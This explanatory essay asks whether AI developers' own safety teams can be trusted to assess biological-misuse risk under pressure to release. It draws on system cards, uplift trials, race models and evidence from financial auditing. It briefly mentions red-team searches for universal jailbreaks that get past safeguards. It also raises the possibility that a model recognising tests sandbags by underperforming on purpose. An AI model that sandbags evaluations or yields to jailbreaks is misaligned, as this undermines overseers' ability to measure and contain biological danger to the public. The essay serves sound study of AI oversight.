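# Whether AI developers' own safety teams can be trusted to prevent biological misuse under pressure to release

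## How a developer tests for and blocks biological misuse

Biological misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of an AI model to help make, obtain, modify or release a pathogen or toxin in order to harm people. The concern is mainly about general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can explain research papers, analyse data and help plan laboratory work. Their developers employ safety teams to test for this danger, build safeguards and advise on release. People disagree about whether the public can rely on those teams when the companies that pay them lose money by delaying release.

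Biological attacks could vary greatly in scale. A toxin, which is a poison made by a living organism, harms only the people who take it in. Some pathogens also spread poorly between people, so an attack harms only those exposed to the release. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. A contagious agent could cause a pandemic. Developers write their strictest rules for the largest harms, which they define with terms such as "severe" harm or "catastrophic" damage, so a model could become quite useful to a poisoner without triggering those rules.

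The risk also depends on whom the model helps. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes two dangers: people with minimal expertise might recreate known threats, and highly skilled people might get help in creating bioweapons. A novice lacks skills that many scientists already have, and a model could supply some of them. An expert who wants a new agent needs judgement about which untried idea would work, which is scarcer than those skills. Novices are far more numerous, but there might be no vaccine or treatment ready for a new agent. Access to laboratories and materials remains an obstacle, though OpenAI called it "not absolute". For both groups, developers try to estimate uplift, which is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than with the internet and other ordinary means.

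### Capability tests

Anthropic released its newest model on 9 November 2026 under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Before any of that, the developer tests what the model can do. Anthropic's employees do most of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, states that the company ran most evaluations in-house. (A system card is the report on tests, safeguards and risk judgement that a developer publishes with a model.) To measure dangerous ability, testers use a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Some of the biology tests are automated, with software scoring the model's results on scientific tasks,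 while others need people.

In tests of Mythos 5.2, teams used the model to write technical reports, which graders scored. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results from Anthropic's card. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. The model evidently saved the teams a good deal of time but did not give them a workable plan.

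OpenAI tested somewhat different skills in GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model it released the same month. Turner (2026) quotes the company's descriptions of the tests in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one in-house test, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test draws on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have already read the answers. In another, the model must invent a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately.

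Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested the model in a simulated laboratory, where it had to modify three harmless organisms over what would have been several weeks of work, without further guidance once the run began. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be worrying. Two outside experts in pandemic science also questioned a version of the model with its restrictions removed, imitating an attacker who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. They judged the model weak at producing new ideas.

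### Comparison with a threshold

Next, the developer compares the results with its safety framework, a published set of rules that links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google has a similar framework with its own levels. Each framework sets capability thresholds at which the developer must strengthen its protections. The developer itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

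OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the company's lower threshold for biology, called High, as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Under the framework's April 2025 text, a model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it could either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once someone connects it to laboratory equipment, carry out the full engineering of a threat with no human involvement. The simulated laboratory test is relevant to the second condition.

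Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons together. CB-1 is for known weapons and CB-2 is for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to depend on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to raise the threshold, because a model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing any of them.

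A developer can apply a rating before it has proof. When OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning version High in August 2025, it wrote that it was acting as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It had given the same reason for rating ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, High. This approach errs towards more safeguards, but it also means that a High rating does not establish that a novice could succeed with the model's help.

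### Choosing safeguards and trying to break them

The rating determines what protections the model needs. Anthropic describes its original policy of September 2023 as a series of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. These would protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called the safeguards for dangerous biological ability ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, so the term refers to a standard of protection, unlike CB-1, which describes what a model can do. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model beyond the threshold only after it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

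Employees build the protections in layers. Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the model itself. Developers used to train models either to help fully or to refuse outright, which works badly in biology, where a detailed answer may be dangerous even when a general one is harmless. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a training method that rewards safe answers, which may be useful but less detailed, instead of sorting users into good and bad. System-level safeguards are outside the model. They are mainly classifiers, separate programs that examine requests or answers and block those they recognise as dangerous.

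Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When the classifiers block a task, Claude Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic rates Opus 5 itself at CB-1, so it is not harmless, and protection then depends on its own safeguards.

Classifiers that block dangerous biology questions also block harmless ones, so Anthropic lets scientists with legitimate work apply for fewer restrictions, an arrangement known as trusted access. Users vetted through its Life Sciences Verification Program get Mythos, the version with fewer biological restrictions. Developers also keep adjusting their classifiers to block fewer harmless questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut that model's biology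 blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks is consistent with that claim, since a more accurate filter stops fewer harmless requests, but a more lenient filter would also produce it.

Testers therefore attack the safeguards directly. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model answers what it should refuse. Above all, they look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many requests. Before releasing the first Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had its internal red team (employees who play the attacker) test the model and offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public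 use* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak. This is reassuring about attackers with similar skill and patience, but less so about a determined group with more time.

Such tests can lead developers to make further changes to their models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, resisted jailbreaks less well than before. It then adjusted what the models refuse, which thezvi describes as a partial remedy in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

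Outside testers sometimes check the refusals as well. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* how it tested an earlier OpenAI model on benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. (Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate research and weapons.) The model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models on this test refuse more than 90% by combining model-level and system-level safeguards. OpenAI, which again decides for itself what counts as sufficient, nonetheless concluded in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

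### Release and monitoring

The company then decides whether to release the model. Its internal rules determine which executives or board members can approve the release and who can overrule them. Outside evaluators can inform the decision, and Anthropic states that their input "contributes to" its risk judgements and launch decisions. A company can release a model despite doubt about its rating. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

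Governments can influence when a model is released. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the government's request it first released the models to a small group of trusted partners.

After release, the safety team uses automated systems to flag suspicious conversations. Staff investigate them, and the company can suspend the account or alert the authorities. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that some of the people involved had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was for help making a virus more harmful.

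None of the biological cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is weak evidence that those models' stronger safeguards work, because Fable had been open to the public for less than three of the nine months and Anthropic presented a selection of notable cases, not a full count. Monitoring may also have missed misuse that the monitors did not recognise.

### Where the leading models stand

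OpenAI and Anthropic each judge that their own leading models of late 2026 have all passed the lower biological threshold and that none has reached the upper one.

| Model | Date | Developer's rating for biology and chemistry | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High | thezvi, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic |
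| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Not CB-2; the preceding version was already at CB-1 | thezvi, on Anthropic's card |

Models are getting closer to the upper threshold, and the companies acknowledge it. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June 2026, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but not in biology. It says it is beginning to prepare for crossing "our Critical threshold", which Mowshowitz takes to mean the biological one. He doubts that Astra has already crossed it, but he isn't confident of that.

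### Who does the assessing

Each of these ratings rests mainly on first-party assessment, in which a developer examines its own model. In a second-party assessment, the developer hires someone else to do it. A third-party assessor has no commercial tie to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, is a third party. Sequitur and the two pandemic experts are harder to classify, because the OpenAI descriptions Turner quotes do not mention whether the company paid them. Needing access to an unreleased model also ties a tester to its developer, and SecureBio thanked OpenAI's Preparedness team for the opportunity to test before release. Outside testing also covers some dangers better than others. In the summary of its 5.1 card, Anthropic cites an outside tester, the research organisation METR, on the model's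 ability to do AI research, but none on biology.

A developer therefore makes most of these judgements about a product that it wants to sell. OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra as "the best model in the world for scientists", and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the model's scores and costs with those of Claude Fable 5.2, which came out the same month. Anthropic was planning to go public in the same autumn that it judged Mythos 5.2 to fall short of CB-2. If either company had found its model more dangerous, it might have had to delay its release to build stronger safeguards, turn away more of the scientists it hoped to win as customers, or let the other company get ahead.

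## The argument that release pressure makes developers poor judges

Critics who doubt the developers' safety teams argue that even honest people tend to read unclear evidence as favourable when they gain from a release, and that nobody outside the company can see enough to correct them. Some of the reasoning behind this came from inside the industry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if all of them would prefer to invest more.

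### Four conditions of trust

Relying on an internal safety team requires four things. The team must be competent enough that its tests would reveal a danger if there were one. It must want to find danger, and look as hard for reasons to delay as for reasons to release. It must have the authority to act on what it finds. These three conditions determine whether the decision is a good one, but outsiders must also be able to check the team's work to have grounds for believing that it is.

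Three hypothetical cases help separate these conditions. In the first, a team discovers that a new model's safeguards fail too often. It writes a clear memo recommending a month's delay, but the chief executive releases the model anyway. The team is competent and candid, and the company might even publish the memo, but the memo doesn't protect the public because the team has no power to stop the release.

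A safety team could be able and willing to block any release, but have a written exam as its only biology test. A new model might score no better than the old one on that exam, yet be much better at helping people work out why an experiment failed, which the exam doesn't cover. The team would then approve the release in good faith. More power would not help the team, because it needs a better test.

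In the last case the team tests well, has the final say and correctly judges that a model is safe to release, and the company publishes one sentence saying so. A careless company could have published the same sentence, so a reader cannot tell the two companies apart. A long record without a disaster would not help much either, because catastrophes are rare enough that a careless company could easily have the same record.

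Release pressure most directly threatens a team's desire to find danger. None of these cases depends on that desire, which is harder to isolate because it affects the other conditions. A team that would rather not find a problem may choose easier tests or stop looking sooner, and still regard its work as competent.

### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Decisions about biological risk leave wide room for judgement.
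2. The people who make these decisions gain from release.
3. People with such a stake lean towards the conclusion that serves it, often without dishonesty.
4. Outsiders cannot see enough to correct them.

Therefore, nobody should rely on the developers' judgement alone.

A developer's stake in releasing a model can influence its safety decisions mainly where no rule settles the answer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They found no stable scientific consensus and described the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature. OpenAI, for example, has not yet decided what score on its simulated laboratory test would be worrying, which leaves room for judgement.

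Executives and investors gain most obviously from a release. Members of the safety team gain less directly, and some may have taken the job because they fear the technology. But they work for people who want to release the model, and their jobs and the value of any shares they hold depend on the company's success.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use public information, which rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. When developers share more, they can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

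The argument needs all four premises, so each also suggests a remedy. If experts agreed on pass marks for the tests, a developer's stake in release would have less room to bias its judgment, and thorough outside inspection could catch the errors that this bias caused. The argument concerns the conclusions people reach on their own, so it would hold even if nobody had ever reported an executive pressuring a safety team.

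Even if release pressure biases developers' judgement, it doesn't follow that their judgement is worthless, because they know more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take roughly this position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. Under the motto "trust but verify", they recommend building on the industry's expertise while having independent parties check its safety claims.

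Release pressure biases developers toward reassuring conclusions. When a company announces that its model is more dangerous than the last one, and accepts burdensome safeguards as a result, it is speaking against its own interest, so its statement is more credible than a reassuring one. Some doubt is still warranted, because a warning about what a model can do also advertises the model.

### Who pays for a mistake

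A developer could assess the evidence correctly and still release a model too early, because other people would suffer some of the harm from a disaster. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a firm has a model ready and could spend four more weeks strengthening its safeguards. The delay would cost the firm $400 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $1 billion, so society should want the firm to wait. But the firm would bear only $20 billion of the loss, counting damages, lost customers and the fall in its value. Waiting would therefore reduce its expected loss by only $200 million, which is less than the delay costs, so it releases the model.

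Economists call the remaining $80 billion a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Whether it changes the decision depends on how much of the loss the firm would bear and how expensive the delay is:

| Cost of delay | Loss the firm would bear | What waiting saves the firm | Firm's choice | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | $20bn | $200m | Ship | Wait |
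| $400m | $50bn | $500m | Wait | Wait |
| $150m | $20bn | $200m | Wait | Wait |
| $700m | $50bn | $500m | Ship | Wait |
| $1.2bn | $20bn | $200m | Ship | Ship |

In the last row, the delay costs more than the harm it prevents, so a safety team that always recommended waiting would be wrong. The example also treats the firm's loss as society's loss. If rivals make the sales instead, society loses less than the firm does, although people who would have used the model for good purposes also lose something.

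One remedy would be to make firms pay for more of the harm. If a delay costs $400 million, the firm would choose to wait once it expected a catastrophe to cost it more than $40 billion. But a court would first have to find that the model made a difference, which could be difficult if the attacker had also used textbooks and other models. If victims won only half the time, awards would have to exceed $80 billion to have the same effect. Askell and colleagues also point out that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes because it cannot lose more than it is able to pay. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, waiting would save society $10 billion but still save this firm only $200 million.

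Reputation might fill some of the gap, since a company that causes harm could lose business even if no court punishes it. Research on pollution suggests that this works poorly when the victims are outsiders. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost them, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and also found no significant reputational penalty on average. One plausible explanation is that pollution mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers, as a biological attack would. A pandemic is much larger than an ordinary pollution case, however, and a developer linked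 to one would probably lose most of its business, but it still couldn't lose more than the business was worth.

In many markets, customers encourage safety by refusing to buy dangerous products or by paying less for them. Askell and colleagues argue that this requires buyers who can judge the danger, which few people can do with a complex AI model. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, they write, but regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of safety failures than AI developers do. Customers also have less reason to reward biological safeguards, which protect other people and sometimes inconvenience the customer. A scientist whose harmless questions are blocked by a classifier, for example, has a reason to choose a more permissive product.

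The people who run a firm may also care about the other $80 billion. The firm in the original example would count more than $40 billion and would wait if they gave harm to outsiders more than a quarter of the weight they gave their own losses, which does not seem a lot to ask. Askell and colleagues doubt that companies care only about profit. They assume it to analyse a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. There is some evidence that leaders are concerned. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned for years that AI might help people to develop bioweapons.

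A firm that cares about the harm can still release too early if it underestimates the danger. Even if it gave full weight to the $100 billion, it would ship if it believed the delay would cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points instead of one, because the expected saving would then be $300 million. If the true figure was one point, the optimistic estimate would do as much damage as selfishness.

### What competition adds

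Suppose a second firm has a similar model and an attacker can use whichever is available, so the risk falls only if both firms wait. If both wait, each loses only $100 million, because customers have nowhere else to go. A firm that waits alone loses $400 million, of which $300 million goes to its rival. A catastrophe would cost each firm $20 billion.

If both firms wait, each is $100 million better off than if both ship. But a firm that ships while the other waits gains $300 million, and if the other ships, waiting costs $400 million and prevents nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by shipping whatever the other does, and so both miss the $100 million they would have gained by waiting.

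In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei fears such a dilemma over existing safeguards. He reports that bioweapon classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and that companies could save money by removing theirs. He thinks no single company can solve this problem by acting voluntarily. He has an interest in saying so, since a rule requiring every company to run classifiers would remove his rivals' cost advantage. But by his account, Anthropic was already paying for its own classifiers without being required to.

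Rivals do share an interest in avoiding a disaster, which could turn governments and the public against the whole industry. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation easier: high shared losses, trust, large shared gains, little to lose if a partner cheats and little to gain by cheating. In the two-firm example, suppose a catastrophe would cost each firm $50 billion. If both wait, each is now $400 million better off, more than the $300 million from shipping alone. A firm would therefore wait if it were confident that its rival would too, but it would still ship if it expected its rival to ship. Shared danger makes cooperation possible here, but each firm also needs some way to check that the other is waiting.

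Concern for the public may not break the deadlock either. Askell and colleagues note that a company could win the race with a system it considers worse than nothing, if it believed a rival would otherwise win with an even worse one.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such competition as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as its own when *e* = 0 and as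 bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

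*s* = µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is less than *en*. If µ is larger, skill matters so much more than cutting corners that every team chooses complete safety. With µ and *e* both at 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. These numbers show which way the risk moves and are not forecasts.

Enmity can exist without ill will. Suppose that losing the race would cost a firm $10 billion and a disaster would cost it $20 billion. A rival's success is then half as bad for the firm as a disaster, so *e* is roughly 0.5, and with five such firms and µ = 1 the chance of disaster is 60%. If each firm had to bear the disaster's full cost of $100 billion, *e* would fall to about 0.1 and all five would choose complete safety. A race is therefore much more dangerous when firms can leave others to bear most of the damage.

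Surprisingly, more information about capability can also raise the risk in the model. For two teams, with µ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if both teams' capabilities are public. In the public case, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. With their newest models only weeks apart, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can assume that it has a comfortable lead. This result is not a reason to keep safeguards secret, because the information that raises the risk in the model is about capability.

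Unlike the loser of this race, an AI company that comes second can still sell its product and try again with its next release, which should reduce the pressure. Askell and colleagues add that being first may not be much of an advantage, since companies that enter a market later often do better. However, only the winner's precautions matter in the model, whereas in reality a would-be attacker can look for the least protected of several products. The teams in the model also know exactly how safe their AI is. Real developers have to estimate this, so the model leaves out the possibility that they deceive themselves.

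### Evidence from financial auditing

Auditors have faced a similar conflict for much longer. American law requires publicly traded companies to have independent auditors check their accounts, but each company hires and pays its own auditor. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that clients were more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. It also reports that by 1999 the major accounting firms made 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, so an unhappy client could cost them more than the audit fee.

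The article calls the result "moral seduction". It argues that deliberate corruption is the exception and that most professionals don't notice the pressure on them building up. People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and examine contrary evidence more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This could matter at an AI company where executives propose a release date and the safety team only has to decide whether to object.

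Small concessions can lead to larger ones. The authors imagine an auditor who accepts a borderline practice one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would mean admitting an earlier mistake. By the fourth year the two are hiding the problem together. A safety team that approves a new model every few months might face the same difficulty, since it is awkward to reject a result it accepted last time.

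This research also casts doubt on reputation and liability as protections, because people often risk a larger loss to avoid a smaller, certain one. An auditor who objects loses income and goodwill immediately, whereas a lawsuit for staying silent is uncertain and may be years away.

Later experiments tested whether professionals can put such pressures aside. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 working auditors five hypothetical accounting problems. Half read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were judging, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, and a second measure, based on the values the auditors themselves thought correct, showed a difference in the same direction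 that was not statistically significant. But the participants had no real client to please, and the consent form had told them the study was about bias.

The auditors on the company's side still rejected its accounting 71% of the time. Their stake shifted their judgement but did not make it useless, so the result supports not relying on such judgements alone more than it supports dismissing them.

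In a second experiment, members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company. The agents then privately estimated the company's value, and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million, although their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

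Agents on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased in private than those whose pay depended on the deal. The experiment had only 56 agents across three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that a developer could not remove the bias just by taking away its safety team's shares and bonuses, because working for one side may be enough to cause it.

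How far this applies to safety teams is open to dispute. Even within accounting, researchers disagree about whether high consulting fees bias audits. Nelson, a critic of the 2006 article, favoured trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Safety staff also differ from auditors. Someone who took the job out of fear of a man-made pandemic starts out biased against release, and may care more about the respect of other biosecurity researchers than about a launch date. Moore and colleagues themselves think that people reason more self-critically when they must answer to experts whose respect they need and whose views they cannot predict.

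They also saw a role for internal watchdogs, but concluded that such groups need legal protection. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on Enron, which later collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Legal protection would help a team that has found a danger and wants to act on it more than one that has persuaded itself there is no danger. How easily a team can persuade itself depends on how clear the evidence is. The 2010 study used accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle, so its results apply to biology only as far as biological tests are similarly open to interpretation.

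## How much biological test results leave to judgement

Developers mostly test a model's knowledge of biology by giving it exam questions and comparing its score with that of human experts. Leading models now beat the experts on most of these exams. It is much harder to tell how much a model would help someone who wants to make a weapon, and honest people can interpret the published evidence differently.

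### What the exams measure

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews how eight developers test for biological danger. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that software marks, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers used three public benchmarks more than any others.

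The hardest of these is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. Its 322 questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments, and many include images. SecureBio wanted questions whose answers are not on the internet and often depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up through practice and seldom write down. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models in the first half of 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best virologists.

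The experts' average is low partly because of how SecureBio marks the test. In the version it recommends, a person must pick every correct answer from a list, so someone who knows most of them can still fail the question. A score of 22% therefore doesn't mean that a virologist gets four-fifths of her laboratory work wrong, or that a model scoring 60% is nearly three times as good.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has multiple-choice questions about ordinary biology research, such as interpreting figures and designing procedures. In one part, the model has to spot an error that the test's writers inserted into a published procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. The third benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers hazardous knowledge in biology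 and chemistry. It was meant mainly to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge, and Ho and Berg thought that many of its questions resembled a science quiz. They consider VCT much more informative than either other benchmark.

By June 2025, models were scoring so close to the maximum on LAB-Bench and WMDP that these benchmarks had largely stopped being useful for measuring how much better a new model was. In early 2023, models had mostly scored below human experts on such benchmarks.

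Developers have therefore added longer tasks that are closer to real research, such as Sequitur's simulated laboratory. Models have more room to improve on these tasks, but there is no agreed pass mark. Turner quotes OpenAI describing three of its newer tests as "exploratory". A safety team can choose between older tests, which have a human score for comparison but are mostly too easy for current models, and newer tests whose scores are hard to interpret.

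Recent results also show no consistent trend. On three of four knowledge benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every model SecureBio had previously tested, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biology. thezvi similarly reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse on those for the High threshold and made small progress on those for Critical. He isn't fully reassured, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Flat scores could therefore mean that the model has not improved, that the tests are too easy to show an improvement, or that the model is sandbagging.

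### Why beating the experts settles little

Ho and Berg argue that benchmark scores are more informative when they are low. A model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably can't help anyone much with it, but one that does well might be very helpful or hardly helpful at all, because the benchmark leaves out much of what a user has to do. Its questions are clear and include all the relevant details, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

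Zhang and colleagues measured part of this loss in a trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks, which the research division of the AI company Scale AI published in February 2026. According to Hindustan Times, novices who took VCT with the help of language models scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts. People with little training can therefore get real benefit from a model, at least on a test. Still, 28% is only about half of what the latest models score by themselves. This comparison is rough because the novices may have used weaker models, but it suggests that much of a model's knowledge doesn't reach an inexperienced user.

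A model that scores below experts could still provide uplift, because a novice can improve with help from any adviser who knows more than they do and is always available. The expert baseline is a natural threshold because researchers can measure it, but the danger doesn't change in any particular way when a model crosses it.

### What happened in the laboratory

Uplift trials test for the danger more directly than exams do. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory over eight weeks in 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet while working on tasks that imitated stages in producing a virus.

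Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Four of the participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the press that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. If models had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the model group would have finished instead of five, and that difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The main result therefore rules out a very large effect from mid-2025 models, such as half of the novices succeeding, but not a doubling of a small success rate.

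Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to work with. They estimated that having a model made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

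One possible explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysis was a joint project of SecureBio and the American research institute RAND.

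A later analysis concentrated on one task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. This part needs only a computer, so a good model should be able to help. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures appeared to come from clumsy or inexperienced laboratory work.

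But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used an incorrect combination in their last attempt. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded. The 12 successes were therefore 41% of those with a workable plan, compared with 21% of the 56 in the original count.

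This estimate probably overstates the novices' manual skills, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. It still changes what the trial implies about later models, because a better model can correct bad advice but can't do a novice's pipetting. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than mid-2025 models did. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

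The history of this trial illustrates how much the evidence leaves to judgement. Two safety teams could have defended opposite readings of the same participants and experiments, one citing them in good faith in February as a reason to relax and the other citing them in November as a reason to worry.

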